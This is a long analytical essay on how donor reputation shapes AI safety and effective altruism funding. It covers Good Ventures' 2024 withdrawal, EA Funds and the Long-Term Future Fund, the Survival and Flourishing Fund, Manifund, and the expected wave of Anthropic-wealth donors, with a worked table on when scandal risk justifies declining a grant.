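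Habryka was about to launch a competing platform, so he had a reason to stress the fund's faults, but later events gave his complaint some support. In October 2026, the fund withdrew its recommendation to John Wentworth over his public statements. This showed that applicants can persuade the recommenders and still lose the money, because the organisers, unlike individual recommenders, can veto a grant.

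Lack of time can also make the fund cautious. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) described his fourth time as a recommender, in a round with more than 200 applications. The fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. Recommenders must at least skim every application, though they don't have to evaluate each one in depth. Recommenders this short of time will find it easiest to support groups they already know, which helps a well-known group even if it has a bad reputation, as Lightcone does, and hurts unknown groups.

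### The funds inside the Centre for Effective Altruism

The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, both part of a programme called EA Funds, pool donations from many people. The first mostly paid for small, early projects on AI risk, and the second pays for projects that build the effective altruism community. The funds' managers pick the grants, but a parent charity is legally responsible for making them.

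The parent organization's power to refuse grants dates back to at least 2019. Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, warned that his and his fellow managers' choices were only recommendations until the Centre for Effective Altruism finished its checks. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) puts the round at $875,150 for 21 grantees.

In 2023, EA Funds tried to become more independent of Open Philanthropy. The chairs of two of its funds, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, planned to step down. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy would help the two funds through the change by matching other people's donations two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. Two years later, the funds moved closer to another organisation that also had a reputation to protect.

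EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in July 2025. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, written by leaders of both, said that managers would still recommend grants and that CEA would check them for legal and other problems, much as the previous parent organisation had. Open Philanthropy would pay for operations but not for grants, and the leaders expected no restrictions in return. They also listed "improving the EA brand" among the merger's goals.

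This matters most for the Infrastructure Fund. Its grantees speak for effective altruism, run events in its name and sometimes compete with the Centre's own programmes. The fund's managers now work for the Centre, even when they are considering grants to its critics. The leaders admitted that they could not entirely rule out bias towards their own organisation, and that the merger could make it harder for the Centre's competitors to get money. They said they did not want to protect the Centre from competition or criticism, and the new checks were similar to the old ones, so the merger may have changed few decisions. Still, a fund whose parent wants to improve a brand will find it harder to support groups that could damage that brand. Habryka expected this kind of caution when he predicted that the fund would not support Lightcone again.

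The Long-Term Future Fund provides better evidence, because its head, Caleb Parikh, explained how working under a parent charity had affected his decisions. He and the other managers closed the fund in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons, including the arrival of other funders and the managers' wish to do other work. Another was that many of the grants Parikh found most exciting created the most legal risk for the Centre. Some went to individuals or companies, and some supported work close to policy. Others created reputational risks for the Centre and for effective altruism. Over time, he wrote, he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around what the Centre could handle.

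Parikh thought this was a reasonable trade for the Centre to make, but he didn't want to make it himself. He also stressed that most of the fund's grants had caused no difficulty. Still, his account is a rare first-hand description of a grantmaker avoiding applications before anyone had refused them. Counting only the grants that the Centre blocked would miss most of this effect, just as Good Ventures' high approval rate doesn't reflect the proposals that staff never made.

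The managers decided to send up to three-quarters of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Habryka expected this to be about $2 million. The rest would start a Transformative AI Fund at the Centre. Parikh wrote that unusual grants remain within the new fund's scope and that the Centre is working on a smoother process for them.

EA Funds has also made private grants, which it does not announce. *Caleb Austin on Manifund processing EA Funds*, an undated set of working notes from Manifold Markets, counts 32 of them among about 300 grants in a year, and mentions medical expenses and poor mental health as matters a grantmaker should not publicise. Privacy can protect a vulnerable person, but it also prevents donors from checking what their money supported. According to the notes, EA Funds would rather avoid such grants too.

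### Manifund's public decisions

The same notes discuss letting Manifund pay out EA Funds' public grants, starting with one or two of about $30,000. Manifund would have suited that job because it publishes each project's proposal, funding goal and donations. Some of its money comes from regrantors, individuals who receive a budget from a donor and choose projects without having to persuade a committee. Readers can see who chose each project.

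A regrantor's name appears beside the grant, which may discourage them from supporting somebody with a terrible reputation. An anonymous recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund can support such a person without ever having to discuss it with strangers. But a public explanation lets other donors check the reasoning, and it leaves less for a journalist to uncover.

Lightcone's early appeal on Manifund shows that a group can be free to raise money and still fall short. The page listed the first Manifest conference among Lighthaven's successes, so donors could see the association before they gave. No parent charity or large donor blocked the appeal, but the page shows $82,005 raised towards a goal of $1 million.

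### Grants that Good Ventures would probably have refused

Of these designs, the S-Process has the clearest record of funding groups that Good Ventures would not. Its 2025 recommendations included about $3.3 million in total for Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Wentworth and FABRIC, $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company that hopes to grow human eggs in the lab, and $60,000 for Nick Bostrom's new group, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. According to Habryka, Good Ventures had stopped funding reproductive technology and would no longer support Bostrom.

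These six recommendations come to about $4 million, or 12 percent of the round. Only Lightcone's exclusion is well documented, and the others rest largely on Habryka's guesses. Most of the remaining money went to groups that a cautious donor could also have supported, such as METR and the RAND Corporation. The more tolerant procedure therefore mostly supported ordinary AI safety work, with a few exceptions.

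Some of the exceptions were also conditional. Of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million, $1.4 million was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other people gave too. The fund uses these pledges to make grantees less dependent on one donor. To collect the money, a controversial group must also find other supporters willing to be associated with it.

Two weaker examples are $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, and $166,000 for the Rethink Priorities team that works on digital minds. They are weaker because Good Ventures became more open to both areas in October 2025.

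The fund's 2026 plans went further into areas that Good Ventures had left. It set aside $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money for each of two rounds, one on animal welfare and one on human self-enhancement, including ways to make people more intelligent. An applicant he disliked would still have had trouble getting a grant, so funding depends on his tastes as well as the fund's rules.

### The new donors from Anthropic

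Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could produce many more donors with their own preferences. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's seven co-founders had committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. That figure covers every cause, and Stan noted that it was a projection, not a promise. But even a twentieth of it would be $2 billion, slightly more than Manifund's projection for all AI safety funding in 2026.

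Most of these people are busy and have never run a foundation, so their advisers will matter a lot. Chen's impression in mid-2026 was that the Anthropic employees who could already sell shares planned to give mostly through Longview Philanthropy. Habryka thought this would make their giving too cautious. He said Longview had to pick grants that looked credible at first sight. He expected many employees to discover within a year or two that their advisers had hidden good projects from them for fear of seeming weird. He also expected advisers to drop some grants because they would anger another client.

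Advisers have a reason to behave this way. They may lose a client over one embarrassing recommendation, but the client will probably never know if they leave out an excellent but odd project. Mowshowitz similarly predicted that the new donors would default to "legible, safe choices" or hand their money to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes. If a hundred donors follow the same adviser, a controversial project may have only one real chance of being funded by any of them.

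Both men were promoting Lightcone Commons as the alternative, and neither gave an example of a grant that Longview had hidden. Longview has also been less timid than Habryka suggested. It invited applications for digital sentience research while Good Ventures was still staying out of the subject. So an adviser can be comfortable with an unusual research question but may still find it harder to recommend a grantee with a bad reputation.

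The new donors may also worry about different risks. People who work at Anthropic have spent years around unusual ideas about AI, and their employer studies the welfare of its own models, so they may see little risk in digital minds research. Funding a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI could be much more awkward, because it might upset their colleagues and, if the campaign worked, reduce the value of their shares. Anthropic's harshest critics could therefore be the groups that go unfunded.

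More donors would help some excluded projects without making the whole field independent. Many of the new donors hold most of their wealth in Anthropic. Good Ventures also has a large stake in the company, and Tallinn led its first major funding round in 2021. If Anthropic's share price fell by half, they could all have less to give at the same time. Stan made this point about the groups that investigate AI companies, whose budgets increasingly depend on those companies' value. Donors could reduce the problem by selling shares early and diversifying, but until they do, a grantee that replaces Good Ventures with five Anthropic employees will still depend heavily on Anthropic.

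## Should a funder's reputation shape which research exists?

Good Ventures admitted in 2024 that it was giving up good opportunities, so anyone who defends its choice needs a reason to decline a grant that would do good. The usual argument is that donors are responsible for what they fund, that one scandal can lower the value of every other grant, that a donor's attention and influence run out before its money does, and that someone else may fund what one donor declines. Each premise is at least partly true, but the first and last weaken as a donor's share of a field grows.

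### What a donor answers for

Moskovitz defended his decision more as a matter of integrity than as a calculation. He wrote to Habryka that he had long accepted he would not live up to Habryka's values, and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own". He has also written that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, guides much of his philanthropy, but that day to day he defers to fixed limits on his conduct. Someone who thinks this way can refuse to pay for a speaker he loathes, even if paying might do more good, for the same reason he would refuse to break a law.

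Habryka answered that a refusal is also an act with consequences. He compared a donor to a manager who hires far too many people and takes no part in training them or setting the company's culture. If the new staff ruin the company, the manager is to blame. In his view, a donor who spends millions bringing people into AI safety but nothing on the places where they argue and learn is similarly responsible. He also thought that anyone who builds a forum will end up hosting people they find despicable, as he had on LessWrong.

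The reply is that a donor is more responsible for what he funds than for what he leaves unfunded, because anyone else with money could have funded the rest. This is convincing for a donor with 1 percent of a field's money, but less so for one with more than half, because few others could have paid. Moskovitz complained that people blamed him "even for the things we don't do", which is unpleasant but hard for a donor of his size to avoid.

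Habryka also thought that wanting to protect one's own reputation was not a good altruistic argument, but that it was fine for Moskovitz to act on that wish because it was his money. That seems right. Donors may refuse a grant because they dislike it, and they need a calculation to justify the refusal only if they claim it is also better for the world.

### How much damage a scandal must do

Suppose a donor with a $600 million portfolio is considering a $2 million grant that would produce $6 million of value, where one dollar of value is the good that the donor's last dollar does elsewhere. Making the grant would then gain $4 million of value. If the grant also has a 5 percent chance of causing a scandal, declining it is right only if the scandal would destroy more than $80 million of value, about 13 percent of the portfolio's total, because a 5 percent chance of losing $80 million is an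 expected loss of $4 million.

| Case | Gain from the grant | Chance of scandal | Loss of portfolio value that justifies declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4 million | 5% | 13% |
| Weaker grant, producing $3 million of value | $1 million | 5% | 3.3% |
| Riskier grant | $4 million | 20% | 3.3% |
| Grant both weaker and riskier | $1 million | 20% | 0.8% |
| Portfolio worth three times what it cost | $4 million | 5% | 4.4% |
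| Scandal also costs the donor personally the equivalent of $40 million | $2 million, after an expected personal cost of $2 million | 5% | 6.7% |

A loss of 13 percent would be very large. Bed nets prevent malaria just as well after a scandal, so most of the damage would fall on grants that depend on trust, such as policy work. If those make up a quarter of the portfolio, the scandal would have to destroy more than half of their value. But damage can last, and a scandal that reduces the portfolio's value by 4.5 percent in each of three years would be enough.

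The table suggests that reputation should often decide close calls but rarely stop an excellent grant. It also shows why reasonable people can reach different decisions even when they agree about the quality of the work and how bad a scandal would be. A staff member who knows the applicant and puts the chance of scandal at 1 percent would decline only if two-thirds of the portfolio's value were at stake. A donor who guesses 10 percent would decline if just under 7 percent were at stake.

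Personal harm to the donor changes the answer less than one might expect, because it also arises only if the scandal happens. In the original example, the donor would have to mind the scandal as much as losing $80 million of value for that alone to justify declining. But Moskovitz's objection to paying for a platform doesn't fit this row of the table, because he would mind having paid whenever a grantee hosted someone he loathed, even if no scandal followed.

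The $6 million is also a guess, and it may be much too low for early work. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to a side project run by some students, which became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to Coefficient Giving, the first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A reviewer who compares a vividly imagined scandal with a typical result will miss rare successes like this, which can account for much of a portfolio's value.

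### Attention as a cost

A donor who feels responsible for a grant gives it attention even if no scandal ever happens. Suppose a donor works 500 hours a year on the $600 million portfolio and makes it 10 percent better. That work is worth $60 million, or $120,000 an hour. The $2 million grant would then stop being worthwhile if it took more than 33 hours of the donor's time. A $200,000 grant with the same rate of return gains $400,000, so a little over three hours would cancel the benefit. One long argument on a forum could take that long.

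This is the best justification for what Good Ventures did in 2024, because the areas it left were small and it was less confident in them. This justification has little to do with embarrassment, since a small, dull grant that kept raising questions would fail the same test.

A critic could reply that donors don't have to spend this time, because they can let specialists choose and decline to discuss the results. Tuna came close to recommending this in her interview with Stanford PACS. She said one of philanthropy's most underused advantages is the freedom to act under uncertainty and take risks, including by supporting work that "doesn't appeal to a wide audience". She also said that donors constantly make decisions they cannot fully defend yet, and that she relies on expert grantmakers because they are closest to the work.

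Her main examples were in science, where failed projects usually attract little notice. A vaccine that doesn't work costs the donor money but doesn't make anyone angry. So her argument supports risking failure more clearly than risking scandal. Moskovitz had also tried delegating and disliked too many of the results, and delegation saves donors attention only if they can accept decisions they learn about later.

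A funder can hire more people to read applications, but it can't regain lost influence as easily. A senator who has stopped taking its grantees seriously won't change his mind because they have more staff. This premise therefore applies most strongly to funders that need politicians to listen, as AI safety funders do, and hardly at all to those that mainly pay for laboratory research.

### Whether somebody else will pay

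A donor who expects to be replaced can reasonably be much more cautious. If the $2 million project has a three-in-four chance of finding another donor whose money would otherwise do an ordinary amount of good, declining loses an expected $1 million of value, not $4 million. A scandal that would destroy 3.3 percent of the portfolio would then be enough to justify declining, provided the first donor escapes the harm by doing so.

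Reputational harm doesn't always stay with the funder, though. One commenter in the 2024 discussion pointed out that news articles described Lighthaven as an effective altruist venue whether or not Open Philanthropy funded it. When the harm falls on the whole movement, refusing a grant prevents it only if no one else funds the project and it doesn't go ahead.

The most serious objection to this premise is that a dominant funder's refusal can end a line of research. Good evidence shows that a refusal can slow research down. Wild animal researchers cut their grants and Lightcone came close to closing, but other donors kept both going, and research on insects and digital minds also continued. No comparable evidence shows that an entire field ended. But nobody can count the groups that people decided not to start, and young fields depend most on new groups.

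Other claims about the funder's dominance are conjecture. One LessWrong commenter thought that the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety, might never have appeared if the people behind it had been closer to Open Philanthropy. The commenter described a culture in which people checked with one another before saying or doing anything, and criticised action much more readily than inaction. The commenter may be right, but the claim depends on a guess about what particular people would have done. The commenter also thought it plausible that Open Philanthropy's gatekeeping had sometimes prevented real harm.

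### Quality, pressure and the appeal to other donors

Critics also argue that a project's associations are weak evidence of its quality. Habryka told Moskovitz that he could fund the rationalist community without belonging to it, and that if its norms were as bad as Moskovitz thought, this would show up as a lack of impact. Open Philanthropy's own surveys indicated that LessWrong had greatly influenced people's careers, which is some evidence for the claim about quality. But this does not refute Moskovitz, who accepted that supporting the community might have positive expected value. He thought the association was harmful, which could be true even if the work was good.

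The objection is much stronger when a reviewer lets concerns about reputation affect their estimate of a grant's value. Habryka expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of cost-effectiveness to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, because staff need to stay on good terms with their main donor and long disagreements are tiring. He gave no example of a distorted estimate, but this kind of pressure is common in workplaces. A funder could guard against it by having staff write down what a grant is worth before anyone discusses how it will look. The funder would then have at least an internal record of the estimated value of each grant it refused.

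Another objection is that giving in to pressure invites more of it. Habryka guessed, less confidently than he held his other views, that Moskovitz had made his own life more unpleasant in the long run by showing he was vulnerable to reputational threats. This logic is sound if critics notice that pressure works, but there had been no public campaign against shrimp or wild animal research, and Good Ventures had not mentioned reputation in its announcement. Political attacks did increase later, but for reasons that had little to do with the exit, so the objection remains conjecture. If it is right, it is also an argument against openness, because a funder that publicly says it left a field over bad press shows critics that bad press works.

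Habryka based his claim that unusual work attracts large donors on the examples of Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. He thought that the Future of Humanity Institute, and research on questions such as uploading minds to computers, had helped to bring them in. Moskovitz replied that a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He suggested that Habryka could treat the episode as evidence about how attractive these ideas were to people he might care about, and accused him of concluding instead that "it is the constituents who are wrong!" Habryka conceded that he should revise his views somewhat in light of this evidence.

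Three donors are not much evidence, even though McCaleb's foundation later stepped in. Moskovitz was put off, and he has given far more to AI safety than any of them. Donors who looked at the movement and left have no reason to say so, so the visible donors make unusual work look more attractive to donors than it is.

### Whether the areas had drawn bad press

In 2024, a reader objected that the areas Good Ventures was leaving had drawn little bad press. That was probably true, but those areas made up less than 5 percent of Good Ventures' grants. If hostile coverage were proportional to money, only about two out of 40 critical articles would have been about them, so finding almost none doesn't show that they were safer per dollar.

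Another commenter pointed out that strangeness and reputational risk are different things. Many people thought buying Wytham Abbey was inconsistent with the movement's values, though there was nothing strange about the purchase. Shrimp welfare is strange, but a charity that says it wants to help shrimp and then does so isn't hypocritical. A funder that screens out whatever sounds odd could easily approve another purchase like Wytham Abbey.

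AI was still the main target in 2026, but the attacks also extended to animal welfare. Forlini reported that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom" (*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). Curi and Caputo described an effort by the president's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of that view (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). In October, Olson wrote that the White House had emphasised the parts of effective altruism furthest from ordinary charity, including its strong interest in animal welfare (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). Singer quoted an internal memo circulating in the White House that accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families" (*The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, 2026).

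So Moskovitz had some reason to think that shrimp could become a political liability. The memo also shows that one donor's exit can do little to prevent this. Critics of the movement used shrimp against it even though Good Ventures had announced its withdrawal more than two years earlier. They also targeted a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared the badness of an adult's death with that of an infant's, and no grant policy adopted in 2024 could have removed that post.

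It is also unclear how much damage such attacks do, since a hostile memo is evidence only that somebody expects an argument to work. Singer, the moral philosopher whose writing helped to start the movement, cited a finding in The Economist that most people who know what effective altruism stands for support it. He isn't neutral, though, and people who know about the movement may be more sympathetic than people who have only heard a slogan about shrimp.

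### How much applicants need to know

Applicants want to know a funder's limits so that they don't spend a year building something it will never support. Other people need to know them too. One commenter had met people who assumed that if Open Philanthropy divided its budget in a certain way, they would reach the same conclusion themselves. That assumption is unreliable when a donor's personal limits affect the division. The commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy regularly remind readers that its priorities partly reflected the opinions of Moskovitz, Tuna and its senior staff, and that many of those opinions were private. Another reader asked whether staff would comment on the grants they would have recommended without the new policy, because he and other donors might want to fund them.

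Moskovitz, however, worried about "attack surface". He said people were debating the limits in his private messages as well as in public. He imagined someone asking why Good Ventures had not explained itself more thoroughly on the forum, and answered, "Because we've communicated on the forum before". Publishing the limits could also hurt other people. If a funder announced that it would not support groups close to a named person, it would harm that person far more than a quiet refusal would.

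A commenter suggested that the announcement's lack of detail had caused some of the trouble, because confusion grows unnoticed and comes out all at once when people finally get a chance to speak. This is plausible, given how much Moskovitz explained in the discussion. Another reader thought that Open Philanthropy's public statements had come to seem carefully worded to be defensible while saying only true things, but found Moskovitz's own comments straightforward and helpful. His openness earned him some trust, but he found it so frustrating that he decided speaking up had been a mistake. Nobody knows whether a fuller announcement would have shortened the argument or given people more to argue about.

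Applicants mainly need to know which subjects a funder excludes, while most of the arguments that wore Moskovitz out were about why subjects were excluded. Good Ventures could therefore have compromised by publishing a list of excluded subjects, with a date for reviewing it, and declining to discuss its reasons. This would have done it little harm, since readers worked out most of the list within months.

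Limits on associations are harder to publish. A rule such as "No grants to groups close to the rationalist community" is insulting and too vague for applicants to use. A funder could instead let any group ask privately whether it is eligible, and promise a yes or no within a couple of weeks. Some groups would publish their answers and complain. But a rejected group would lose two weeks rather than the months it takes to prepare a full application, and it would know that the refusal was not a judgment of its work.

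### Notice, endowments and separate brands

Longer notice is the simplest of the other remedies. Two years' notice helped Wild Animal Initiative keep most of its staff. A funder could base the notice period on how dependent it has let a group become, perhaps giving one year to a group that gets a fifth of its income from the funder and three years to one that gets most of it. Longer notice is less attractive to a donor worried about reputation, because the donor's link to the group continues in the meantime. Paying the whole exit grant at once would partly solve that problem. Longer notice also doesn't help people whose projects don't exist yet.

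A more ambitious idea is for the donor to give a large endowment to a separate organisation that makes its own decisions. A forum member suggested in 2024 that Good Ventures could then tell critics that the purpose was to diversify decision-making and that it did not control the grants. Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, and that his team had "politely and quite correctly" told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer. He wrote that the world still held him and Tuna responsible for every grant that followed from their decisions, whoever made the choices in between, and gave the Boudin grant as an example.

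That grant is an imperfect comparison, because it went directly to the group that later supported Boudin, while an endowment would have added another step. But critics have since traced AI safety money through several organisations, so Moskovitz's prediction is probably right. An endowment also wouldn't resolve his private objection, since he would still have paid for the platform and would have given up any chance of stopping it.

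Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation. He thought putting extra layers between a donor and work the donor wants to support quietly is usually harmful, because it destroys trust. He favoured an endowment because it would create a funder whose decisions Good Ventures could not control, which is the better argument for one. But an endowment would be expensive. At a payout of 5 percent a year, it would take $40 million to replace the $2 million a year that Wild Animal Initiative lost. Habryka thought it was already too late, while Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if the field could not find a real variety of donors.

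Separate brands would have fewer drawbacks. Habryka thought that if a new donor had more than about $200 million, some of Open Philanthropy's staff should leave to set up a new organisation for that donor. He doubted that staff who worked with both donors could ignore Moskovitz's preferences. Another commenter thought this was too pessimistic, and guessed that many think tanks had started with one funder but came to advise several and have their own reputations. Moskovitz hoped that other donors would give Open Philanthropy "governance independence". He said his apparent power came from the lack of alternative funding, not formal control, and he offered to leave the board. Most of Open Philanthropy's money still comes from Good Ventures.

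One LessWrong commenter wanted a funder that would embrace its bad reputation. It would support rationalist groups, outreach to Republicans and research on human enhancement, and accept that the media would call its donor an evil mastermind forever. The commenter also imagined a left-leaning counterpart for wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds, and thought that even $10 million to $100 million would be enough to start either one. Such a funder would protect Good Ventures' name well. It might do less for AI safety, because readers who think cranks run the whole field won't check who funded each project.

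Grantees can also distance themselves from effective altruism. An animal advocate in the 2024 discussion said that animal and global health groups should do this if their image was at risk, and that the movement should not drop the risky work to protect them. Each group could then judge how much the association mattered to it. This is sensible for a charity that distributes medicine, but a policy group that hides its main funder could look worse when a reporter finds out, as Horizon's critics showed.

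### More donors

More donors would address several of the premises. A donor could decline a project without deciding its fate, because the applicant could go to someone else. *An update from Good Ventures* hoped that this would lead to "healthier and more resilient ecosystems". Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had earlier refused to pay for developing and running Lightspeed Grants, a programme he designed to help new donors give money away, and that its staff had discouraged him from working on it and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One reader thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for these himself, since he was the donor using them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged this work, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

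Grantees had few ways to find other donors on their own. One commenter observed that most funders give a charity roughly what its work costs, which leaves nothing for finding new supporters, while a growing business may spend 20 to 60 percent of its budget on sales and marketing. The commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy spend 20 to 40 percent of its money on this kind of growth. That seems far too high for a funder whose grants already do a lot of good, but a grant that included even 5 percent for fundraising would reduce the harm if the funder later left.

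By late 2026, the new money existed, at least on paper. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the pledge by Anthropic's founders at $112 billion. That summer, Berger said he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected medium-sized donors to be especially important.

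Many medium-sized donors would help excluded projects more than one new very large donor would. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, for example, will receive 5 percent of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the first day's trading price. But the company will own the fund, so an embarrassing grant could hurt its business as well as its philanthropy, and it has more to lose from a scandal than Moskovitz does. According to Olson, Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups that try to change AI laws will probably need other funding for that work.

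Individual employees may be bolder funders, but they can't replace existing ones yet because many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have ever "actually managed to empty the safe".
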